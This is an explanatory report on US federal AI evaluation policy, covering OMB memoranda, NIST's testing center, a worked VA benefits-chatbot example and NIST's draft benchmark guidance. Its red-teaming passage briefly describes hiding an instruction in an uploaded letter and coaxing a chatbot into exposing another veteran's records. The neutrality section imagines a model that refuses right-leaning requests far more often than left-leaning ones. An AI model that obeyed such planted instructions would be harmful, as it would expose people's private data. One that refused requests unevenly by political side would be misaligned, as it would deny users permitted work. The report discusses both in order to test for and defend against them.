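# US federal guidance on evaluating AI: agency use, national-security tests and keeping both current

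## Federal AI testing: the terms, the agencies and the instructions

The US government tests AI for two broad reasons. A civilian agency has to find out whether an AI tool does its job and complies with the law before using it. Defense, intelligence and security agencies also worry that a model might help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon, even if no agency uses that model. The White House addressed both concerns in America's AI Action Plan, a set of policy recommendations published on 23 July 2025. An order from President Trump, printed in the Federal Register (2025) that January, had given his advisers 180 days to write the plan.

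The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), quoted here from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, makes many recommendations about evaluation. Two short ones cover agencies' own tests and the upkeep of national-security tests. The White House wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, to publish guidelines and resources so that agencies can evaluate AI systems themselves, "for their distinct missions and operations and for compliance with existing law". It also wants NIST's AI testing center, the national security agencies and research institutions to "build, maintain, and update as necessary" national-security evaluations. The sentence about these evaluations appears twice in the plan, under frontier models (the most capable models of the day) and under biosecurity.

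Neither recommendation has a deadline. The White House said agencies and researchers should meet at least twice a year to share what they have learned about building evaluations. But it did not say how often the national-security tests should be updated or what should prompt an update, so the people who run a test have to judge when it is out of date.

### Models, systems and tests

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) wants a chatbot to answer veterans' questions about disability pay, tuition and burial allowances. The model is the trained network that produces the text. VA would probably buy it from a company that sells the same model to banks and software firms. The system is the model plus VA's instructions to it, the search tool that fetches current benefit rules, any personal records the chatbot can open, the filters on its answers, and the people who use it. Even an excellent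 model will quote the wrong sum if the search tool returns last year's payment rates. A good test result for the model therefore does not guarantee a good result for the system, so VA has to test the chatbot as veterans will use it.

An evaluation is a planned test or study that produces evidence about what a model or system does, to inform a stated decision. VA's decision might be whether to open the chatbot to the public or whether to switch to a newer model. If a few staff members try the chatbot for an afternoon and like it, they have not evaluated it, because they never decided what they needed to learn or what result would stop the launch.

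A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. VA could write 500 questions, have experienced claims staff agree on the answers, and count how many each candidate model gets right. The comparison is fair because every model answers the same questions, and VA can rerun it with little effort whenever a new model comes out. However, a benchmark covers only what its writers thought to ask.

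Red-teaming doesn't use the fixed list. Testers act as adversaries and look for failures. For example, they try to talk the chatbot into revealing another veteran's records, or hide an instruction inside an uploaded medical letter to see whether the chatbot follows it. Finding a failure proves that it is possible but doesn't measure how often ordinary users will run into it. If the testers find nothing, they may have lacked time or imagination.

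Defense and standards bodies use a wider term, TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation), for all the checks on a system. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, for instance that every answer links to a rule now in force. Validation checks whether the system serves its purpose, which here means that veterans who use the chatbot go on to claim what they are legally owed. A chatbot could pass verification and fail validation if its answers linked to all the right rules but few veterans could understand them.

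A national security agency might test the same model and never ask it about benefits. Its testers would want to know what the model could do for a skilled attacker with no VA filters in place, and VA's 500 questions would not measure that.

### Who tests, and who writes the rules

Several federal bodies influence the VA chatbot before a veteran uses it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, issues binding rules for civilian agencies, including a requirement to test some kinds of AI before use. NIST writes voluntary guidance on how to measure and manage the risks. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates contracts for models and hosts some of them for other agencies. The White House proposed in the Action Plan that GSA run a procurement "toolbox" from which any agency could choose among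 several models and see how other agencies use AI. VA evaluates the chatbot, since it is best placed to know what a correct answer about a burial allowance looks like.

NIST's testing center works on the models themselves. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its mandate has six parts, which NIST sets out on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*:

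- helping to develop security guidelines and voluntary industry standards;
- signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
- comparing American systems with those of adversaries, and following the spread of foreign ones;
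- looking in adversaries' systems for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden behaviors that someone has planted);
- developing evaluation methods with other agencies, among them the defense, energy and homeland security departments;
- representing US interests abroad on regulation and standards.

That list does not include helping a department such as VA test its own tools. The closest item is developing methods with other agencies, and the agencies NIST names there are mostly concerned with security. The Action Plan gives the job of supporting civilian evaluators to CAISI and the rest of NIST.

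CAISSI is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the technology companies, while others expect the closer tie to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed. Without those reports, civilian agencies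 cannot use the results. CAISSI's draft guidance is still being released. On 24 November, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked the public to comment on a CAISSI draft about measuring uplift, or how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have.

Other agencies do the classified testing, each for its own mission. The National Security Agency (NSA) assesses what models can do in cyber operations. The Energy Department has the nuclear expertise and the national laboratories. The War Department, as the administration has called the Defense Department since September 2025, tests what its forces and offices will use. The White House's Action Plan proposes a virtual proving ground for the department's AI and autonomous systems, and calls for the Director of National Intelligence to publish a standard on AI assurance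 for the intelligence agencies.

### Timeline

- 2023: The Biden administration establishes the AI Safety Institute within NIST, with a mission that includes evaluating advanced models.
- October 2024: President Biden signs NSM-25, a national security memorandum that makes the institute the main government contact for developers who volunteer their models for testing.
- April 2025: OMB issues two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it.
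- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turns the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, under which the NSA and other agencies are to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities.
- 5 June 2026: Trump signs NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on speeding up the use of frontier models in national security work.
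- 29 September 2026: Trump orders the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI becomes CAISSI in the weeks that follow.

The 2025 renaming came with a change of direction. The AI Safety Institute's mission had been to lead US efforts on AI safety and trust, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He gave CAISI a mandate centered on security, competition with foreign systems and service to industry. The 2026 renaming changed little besides the wording, since CAISSI's six tasks are almost exactly those Lutnick set for CAISI, with "AI" replaced by "SI".

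The order behind the latest change, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on it are both dated 29 September 2026. The Federal Register printed the order on 2 October at 91 FR 63129, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a web page that tracks how fast agencies adopt the term. By 30 September, NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, had the title *Super intelligence* (2017). It is less clear exactly when the center changed its own name, but the Associated Press wrote on 8 November that it had carried the old one "until recently". Agencies do not need to alter documents they have already issued, so CAISI still appears in older titles. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found the old and new terms side by side on State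 Department and Energy Department pages in December.

### What guidance can compel

Officials use the word "guidance" for documents that differ widely in how binding they are. A NIST guideline is not binding on its own. Congress required NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework, but the House Science Committee (2026) describes the framework as voluntary. A guideline can become binding if OMB tells agencies to follow it or an agency writes it into a contract. Under federal information-security law, the Commerce Secretary can also make NIST's security standards compulsory for civilian agencies' systems.

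An OMB memorandum binds the agencies within its scope. Part of its authority comes from the President and part from Congress, which told OMB in the AI in Government Act of 2020 to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. An agency that ignores a memorandum has to answer to OMB, which also reviews its budget. Companies have no such duty, and OMB's rules affect them only when they sell to agencies. If VA needs certain test results before it can launch the chatbot, it can require them in the contract, and a developer that finds the requirement too burdensome can turn down the contract.

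Executive orders are directives from the President to officials in the executive branch, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), therefore requires action from officials but not from AI developers. Several department heads "shall" develop the classified benchmark, while developers "would be able to" bring in their models. Trump specified that the testing provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. He also made the work depend on existing law and available money, and gave no one a right to enforce the order in court. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, raises the concern that the voluntary structure leaves gaps if major developers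 stay out. NSPM-11 also directs officials, who are to work with industry.

Presidents can also rescind executive orders, including those of their predecessors. Biden's order of October 2023 called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems", according to the text on GovInfo. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. The AI Safety Institute continued to operate but was renamed five months later.

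A statute binds both agencies and companies until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. Bills to require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment were still proposals when the Congressional Research Service wrote in July 2026. But the administration had already used export controls, a power based on existing statute, to make Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

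The renaming order had the same limit. Trump could tell officials to write "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports, but he could not change the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress put in the US Code. The order therefore uses that definition for the new term, Giella reports, so a NIST draft about "SI" covers the same technology as an older one about "AI". Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to send him proposed legislation with a new definition, according to Inside the Suits. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, whom the order does not bind, told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

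The Action Plan has less force than an order or a statute because each of its recommendations takes effect only when an official with the authority acts on it. If VA builds its chatbot, OMB's memorandum will determine whether VA has to test it first. NIST's guidelines can help VA decide how to test it, but VA may choose a different method unless OMB or another authority has made the guidelines binding.

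## What an agency must show before it relies on an AI system

Before VA opens its benefits chatbot to the public, it needs evidence that the chatbot will answer questions well enough for the office using it and the veterans that office serves. A system that meets this standard is fit for use. Fitness depends on the setting, so a chatbot that suits VA's education office may be unfit for its burial office, where the rules differ and many callers have just lost a relative. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), its memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI, uses "fit for purpose" for much the same idea but does not define it.

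Agencies can easily mistake a system's general capability, security authorization or legal compliance for fitness. A model may do very well on law and medicine exams and still misquote the burial allowance, because those exams had no questions about VA's rules. Before an information system goes live, a senior official has to sign an authorization to operate, accepting the risks to the agency's data and networks. A chatbot could be authorized and keep every record secure, but still give wrong answers. It could also comply with privacy and discrimination law and be useless. Even an accurate chatbot may be unlawful if it opens records that VA has no authority to use for this purpose.

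### High-impact AI

The main rule on testing before use is memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). OMB reserves the strictest duties for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services, or on critical infrastructure or strategic assets such as classified information. OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including AI that diagnoses patients, screens job applicants or affects people's ability to apply for critical federal benefits. To rebut the presumption, an official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition.

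VA's chatbot is a borderline case. If it screened claims, VA would have to presume it high-impact. If it only answers general questions, VA could argue that it doesn't base any of its decisions on the answers. But a widow who hears from the chatbot that she doesn't qualify may never apply, so VA would never make a decision about her. OMB does not explain whether such an answer would make the chatbot high-impact.

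OMB also does not explain how much weight an output must carry to be "a principal basis". It does say that AI can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. In M-25-22, OMB restates the definition using the phrase "the primary basis", which sounds narrower because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary one.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, took a narrow view of when AI output is a principal basis for a decision. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasoned that the output generally is not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI-assisted work. Agencies could then use AI to assess and recommend job applicants without following the high-impact rules. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center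 for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can strongly influence who gets the job and still be exempt from those rules.

OPM's reasoning depends on officials having time to do a real review, which they may not have. In October an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An agency that wants to rely on OPM's reading could test its reviewers by slipping some wrong recommendations into their work and counting how many they catch.

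If a use is high-impact, OMB requires the agency to follow seven minimum practices:

- test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes;
- complete an impact assessment covering the purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights;
- monitor the AI's performance and any harm after launch;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
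- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- give users and the public a way to send feedback.

An agency that cannot inspect a company's model may test it by sending queries and recording the answers. Somebody in the agency who did not work on the system must review the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The Department of the Interior's plans (2025), for instance, make its chief AI officer responsible for setting up that independent review.

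OMB does not specify how many cases to test or what error rate is too high. It tells agencies to stop using high-impact AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but they have to decide what that level is, so VA would have to set its own numbers. A law review article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), describes the memoranda as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into structures and procedures.

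Pilots are exempt from the practices if they are of "limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies them. OMB sets no maximum for either scale or duration. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

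The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has gone further by letting its chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its bans on certain uses. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the directive allowing this took effect in September 2026. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so formally it cannot override OMB. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that this requirement will restrain an officer determined to justify a waiver.

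### What the purchasing rules add

Agencies buy much of their AI, so their contracts determine whether they can test it properly. OMB memo M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them after that date. It requires agencies to test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. The contract must let the agency keep evaluating the system, for example every quarter.

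For these independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves. The data should resemble the data the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. VA might take real questions from its phone lines, remove the personal details and withhold the questions from the vendor. A vendor that saw them could tune the chatbot to answer those questions and few others.

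OMB's guidance is not entirely consistent here, since M-25-21 also allows an agency without access to the model to give its evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. VA could reconcile the two positions by giving the vendor one set of questions and keeping another secret.

OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it replaces the old one, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. OMB leaves those standards to the contract. For high-impact AI, agencies must also plan how to reassess a system after a significant modification, which OMB defines as a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. But an agency such as the Department of Veterans Affairs may need to repeat a test to find out whether the earlier results still hold.

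GSA now asks vendors to help with this. A contract clause described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) gives contractors seven days to report a material change that makes a model's outputs substantially more biased, weakens its safeguards or degrades its performance. GSA set 19 October 2026 as the effective date but let contracting officers use the clause earlier. Vendors still have to notice the problem, and they probably won't be checking the model's work on specific agency tasks such as burial allowances.

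### Compliance since April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found mixed results. VA had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired another four or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. Five departments, including DHS and Commerce, NIST's parent department, had neither replied nor posted updated inventories.

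One of the DHS tools was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database. Before the deadline, FedScoop found that agents were using it while its impact assessment was unfinished.

Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying tools. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at one of its laboratories as not high-impact. When DHS finally updated its inventory in July, Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without explanation and deleted the safeguards it previously listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a license plate reader back to "pilot", although it had been in operation since September 2025, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The Small Business Administration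 identified no high-impact uses. Its inspector general has since called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

A downgrade may be reasonable. For example, an AI office assistant that drafts emails is unlikely to be the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But outsiders cannot judge a downgrade when the agency gives no reason for it.

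The inventories also reveal little about how well the tools work. VA filled in the fields reporting that it tested its tools, but a reader cannot tell from them how often a tool misses a tumor. Agencies may not be learning much from one another either. The Government Accountability Office found that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). As of August 2026, the Wilson Center could find no public record of how agencies buying AI use the model evaluations from NIST's testing center, then still called CAISI.

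### What guidelines must cover

VA's chatbot shows the steps that NIST's guidelines should explain. All the figures below are invented.

VA should begin with the decision it has to make, such as whether to open the chatbot to everyone on every topic, restrict it to simple questions, or let only its phone staff use it. These options need different tests. If staff will use the chatbot to draft replies, for example, VA has to measure how good the replies are after staff have edited them.

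Next, VA has to establish who will use the chatbot and what they will ask. Users will include veterans, surviving spouses and adult children caring for a parent. Their real questions, such as "my dad died can i get anything", are often messier than the ones officials make up, so VA should take most of its test questions from phone and web records. Those records omit people who gave up before they got through, so VA could ask veterans' organizations what those people wanted to know.

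VA then needs a baseline, which here is its current phone staff. The staff and the chatbot should answer the same questions, and experts should mark the answers without knowing which came from the chatbot. OMB's guidance supports this step because it requires the impact assessment to compare the AI's expected benefit with existing agency processes.

The cost of errors comes next. Suppose VA receives 100,000 questions a month, of which 99,000 are routine, such as when a payment will arrive. A wrong answer to one of these wastes about $20 of a veteran's time. The other 1,000 are serious, such as whether a widow can still claim after missing a deadline. A wrong answer there costs $8,000 on average, because some people give up money the law entitles them to.

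| | Questions a month | Wrong answers from staff | Wrong answers from chatbot | Cost of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99,000 | 5,940 (6%) | 1,980 (2%) | $20 |
| Rare and costly | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 400 (40%) | $8,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,990 | 2,380 | |
| Monthly cost to the public | | $518,800 | $3,239,600 | |

The chatbot's mistakes cost the public six times as much as the staff's, even though it is right 97.6% of the time and the staff 94%. Anyone who looked only at average accuracy would choose the chatbot, and an ordinary test could easily miss the difference in cost. If VA picked 500 questions at random, only about five would be of the costly kind, and the chatbot would get about two of those wrong, which would hardly affect its average. VA should therefore test the costly questions separately, with enough of them that luck doesn't determine the result.

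VA could try to fix the problem by having the chatbot pass costly questions to staff. But the chatbot has to recognize them first. If it recognizes 90%, staff will answer 900 of the 1,000 and get 45 wrong, while the chatbot will answer the other 100 and get 40 wrong. Those 85 errors cost $680,000. With the routine errors, the total is $719,600, which is still worse than using staff alone. More generally, if the chatbot recognizes a share *r* of the costly questions, the proportion of wrong answers to them is 0.05*r* + 0.40(1 − *r*). The total cost falls to the staff's level only when *r* is just over 97%. (This leaves out the staff time that the chatbot saves, as well as the routine questions that it passes on by mistake.)

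VA should set its pass mark before anyone sees the results. Otherwise an official who sees a result of 97.6% may be tempted to decide afterwards that the standard was 95%. If VA set the pass mark at the break-even point, the public would get about 60 wrong answers a month to costly questions, ten more than from staff, and nearly 4,000 fewer wrong answers to routine ones. The total costs would balance, but ten more people a month would each lose $8,000 so that thousands of others could each save $20. VA might reasonably reject that trade and insist that the chatbot do no worse than staff on the costly questions. That decision is VA's to make, though NIST can explain how to calculate the trade.

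A low average error rate can also include a high error rate for a particular group. If one in twenty routine questions is in Spanish, the chatbot's 2% error rate could mean 1.5% in English and 11.5% in Spanish, which is nearly twice the staff's average. OMB requires agencies to describe how they will mitigate harms such as unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't explicitly require them to report error rates by group, and the guidelines should require this.

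Security needs a different kind of pass mark than accuracy does. VA may well tolerate a slightly wrong answer to one veteran's question in 1,000, but if one attack in 1,000 exposes another veteran's medical file, an attacker can automate 1,000 attempts. VA therefore needs to know what a successful attacker could reach. The simplest protection may be to give the chatbot no access to personal records.

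Finally, an official has to accept the remaining risk. OMB wants this official to be at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the program's results. At VA, that might be the head of the benefits office. The official should sign a document stating how many wrong answers VA expects each month, who they are likely to harm, and what would make VA withdraw the chatbot. Just calling the risk "acceptable" is too vague, because nobody could later check whether the chatbot had stayed within that limit.

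### Measuring political neutrality

An agency buying a large language model, the kind of AI that generates text, must also consider its political neutrality. On the day the White House published the Action Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". OMB put it into effect that December with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The order contains two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

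Agencies must write both principles into their contracts for language models. They must request at least four things from the vendor: its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency can ask for more, such as the hidden instructions that guide the model's answers or the results of the vendor's bias tests. But OMB doesn't define a biased result, set a passing score, or require agencies to test for bias themselves. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

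Neutrality can arguably be measured. OMB mentions one method, testing pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester could ask a model for an essay in favor of stricter gun laws and another in favor of looser ones, then do the same for 199 other pairs. If the model refused four of the left-leaning requests and 30 of the right-leaning ones, the tester could tell that it treated the two sides differently without having to know which policies are right. Testers can also compare how many warnings the model adds, and ask readers from both parties to rate the essays without knowing which model wrote them.

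However, equal treatment is not always accurate. A model that defended and attacked the safety of approved vaccines with equal conviction would score well on a paired test but fail at truth-seeking. Testers could use paired prompts for questions of value and check factual answers against the evidence. This works for the gun essays, but many political disputes mix fact and value. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is a factual question, but economists and the political parties disagree about it. The people who sort questions into "fact" and "value" will therefore influence the score.

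Testers will also decide which political viewpoints to compare. A test that compares only Democrats and Republicans could miss a model's unfair treatment of libertarians or socialists. Testers could add more viewpoints, but no list would include everyone. It would be more honest to publish the list and describe the result as "even treatment of these views on these topics".

The order forbids developers to "intentionally" encode partisan judgments, but a test of outputs cannot show intent, since a model might pick up a slant from its training text without any engineer wanting it. The vendor's hidden instructions may provide some evidence. But agencies may not need to prove intent in every case. OMB wants contracts to support termination when a vendor refuses to correct a violation the agency has identified, so an agency could report the lopsided refusals and see whether the vendor fixes them.

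Hickok (2026) criticizes OMB for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor that chooses its own prompts can avoid the topics on which its model does badly. The government could test with secret prompts instead, but its officials answer to a president with political views and could choose prompts that make a disfavored company look biased. As a safeguard, a panel from both parties could write the prompts and publish them after the test.

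GSA's experience suggests that neutrality is hard to write into a contract. An early draft of its clause prohibited "partisan or ideological judgments", according to LexBlog, and a contractor that failed to comply could have lost the contract and had to pay for removing its system. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to a later draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The version GSA issued drops most of the language about unbiased principles and requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to build models that respond accurately and objectively to factual questions. But GSA kept the government's right to run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and to suspend a model at any time. As Will describes it, the clause sets no threshold for either.

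Testers can measure whether a model treats particular views evenly, but they cannot produce a single neutrality score that all sides would have to accept. VA needs much less than that. Few veterans will ask a benefits chatbot about gun laws, though some may ask which party has done more for them. VA could write a few dozen such questions in mirrored pairs and require in the contract that the chatbot give the same kind of answer to both questions in each pair.

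## When a benchmark score supports a conclusion

Suppose a vendor tells VA that its model scored 92% on a benchmark of questions about government benefits, five points ahead of a rival. Before VA lets that lead influence its choice, it needs to know what the benchmark measured, whether a second run would give a similar score, and whether anyone outside the company could reproduce it.

Testers call the thing they want to measure a construct. *Branching Out* (2025), a paper on AI measurement co-written by a NIST associate, quotes a definition of a construct as an abstract concept chosen to explain a phenomenon. "Knowledge of benefits law" is a construct that nobody can see directly, so testers write questions and count the right answers. A test has construct validity if it measures what the decision depends on. VA needs to know whether the chatbot gives veterans answers they can act on. A multiple-choice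 exam on the benefits statutes measures only whether a model can pick the right rule out of four once somebody has worked out the question. It doesn't test whether the model can work out the question from a message like "my dad died can i get anything".

A score is reliable if repeating the test gives nearly the same number. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Engineers also use "reliability" for a property of the system itself. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework uses an international standard's definition of this property, the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval". A reliable test can therefore show that a chatbot is unreliable, for instance if every round of testing finds that it gets the same question right about three times in five.

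A result is reproducible if another team can follow the description of the test and get the same result. This often fails for mundane reasons, such as differences in the "harness", the software that runs a model on a benchmark and grades it. More than two dozen harnesses exist, and IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that evaluations with the same name can give scores up to 20 percentage points apart. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated conflicting scores for one model on a well-known benchmark and found that the testers had used different harnesses.

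A score can have one of these qualities without the others. The statutes exam might give 92% every time, whichever agency runs it, and still be the wrong test. VA could instead ask one claims expert to mark the chatbot's answers to 20 real questions from its phone lines. Those are the right kind of questions, but each answer is worth five points, so another 20 questions might give 75% instead of 95%. VA's technical team might get 84% every week with a setup that nobody wrote down, while the burial office asks the same questions and gets 71%.

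Reliability and reproducibility are easier to check than validity, since testers can run the test again. To judge validity, VA needs people who know what veterans ask and what happens to them when an answer is wrong.

### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

NIST took up these problems in a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI released on 30 January 2026. It covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and of agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in steps. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, explains that no person judges the individual answers in an automated evaluation, and that a language model often does the scoring. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* suggests that such tests may be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise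 or resources, as many civilian agencies are. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff, though it hopes that better reports will also help people who buy AI.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews the draft practice by practice. The draft's three parts follow the order in which an evaluator would work.

In the first part, on objectives, NIST asks evaluators to define what they want to find out and then select a benchmark that meets that objective, considering validity as they choose. NIST also separates objectives that suit automated benchmarks from those that need another method. It notes that evaluators doing high-stakes risk assessments may want to examine a model's best or worst behavior instead of its average. VA would care about the worst behavior if the chatbot could open personal records.

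The second part is about running the test. NIST gives four principles for designing the protocol: comparability, external validity (whether the results carry over to real use), cost control and performance optimization. These can conflict. VA might give every model the same prompt to compare them fairly, or write a different prompt for each to get its best performance. If it wants to learn how the chatbot will do in service, it should use its own instructions and search tool. Each choice is defensible but may produce a different score, so NIST wants evaluators to document their settings, including how many times the model attempts each question. It also discusses sensitivity analyses, in which evaluators vary, for example, the wording of a prompt and see how far the score moves. Evaluators should then keep track of their results and debug the test, since a fault in the harness can be mistaken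 for a weak model.

In the third part, on analysis and reporting, NIST wants evaluators to quantify their uncertainty, to consider publishing results for each question as well as the average, and to make "qualified claims". For VA's vendor, a qualified claim might be "92% on 400 multiple-choice questions in English, with one attempt at each and no search tool". Claiming "expert knowledge of veterans' benefits" would go far beyond that evidence. NIST also describes an emerging practice of releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did during the test.

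The draft covers automated tests, so it doesn't explain how to run red-teaming, trials with real users, or studies of uplift. It concentrates on capabilities, although many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness (how well performance holds up when conditions change). NIST acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective and expects to write voluntary guidelines on other kinds of evaluation. In August 2026, NIST (2026) announced a report on TEVV-Athlon, a customizable framework for assessing the real-world impact of AI systems. VA could use the January draft to run its bank of questions, but it would need other methods for validation.

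NIST does not appear to have finished the document. A list of CAISI's news on NIST's website in early December 2026 included no final version, but this is weak evidence because the list didn't include the January draft either.

Other governments already refer to the draft. CAISI's counterparts abroad belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In July, the network issued its own guidance on automated evaluation (NAAIMES, 2026), which excludes agent evaluations and refers readers to NIST's draft, among other documents, for problems specific to agents. The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results, so an official deciding what to conclude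 from a score will get more help from NIST.

### What commenters objected to

Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026. CAISI said it did not plan to publish them, so outsiders know mostly the objections that commenters posted themselves.

The Princeton researchers mainly object that benchmarks measure little besides accuracy. They studied 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. The same agent often succeeded at a task in one run and failed in the next under identical conditions. Agents often handled technical faults well, such as a service timing out, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction. Most could not predict which tasks they would fail. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while the researchers' overall measure of reliability barely improved. The researchers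 call these findings preliminary, and all the models are now at least about a year old, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed.

The argument doesn't depend on those particular models. Two chatbots might each get 80% of answers right. One always fails the same 20 questions out of 100. If those questions all concern remarried spouses, VA can send that topic to its staff. The other chatbot fails any question one time in five, so it has no weak topic to hand to staff. VA could not tell the two apart from a single run of the test.

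In its draft, NIST presents the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They are surely right about chatbots that answer short questions, because five runs cost little. The requirement is harder to justify for an agent that works for hours on each task, because five runs might mean testing it on a fifth as many tasks.

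The researchers also found that some of the official answers were wrong in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. An agent that confidently solved one of those tasks was marked wrong and looked overconfident. After removing the flawed tasks, the researchers found that nearly all the agents looked better at predicting their own success. They want NIST's advice on debugging to warn about this problem.

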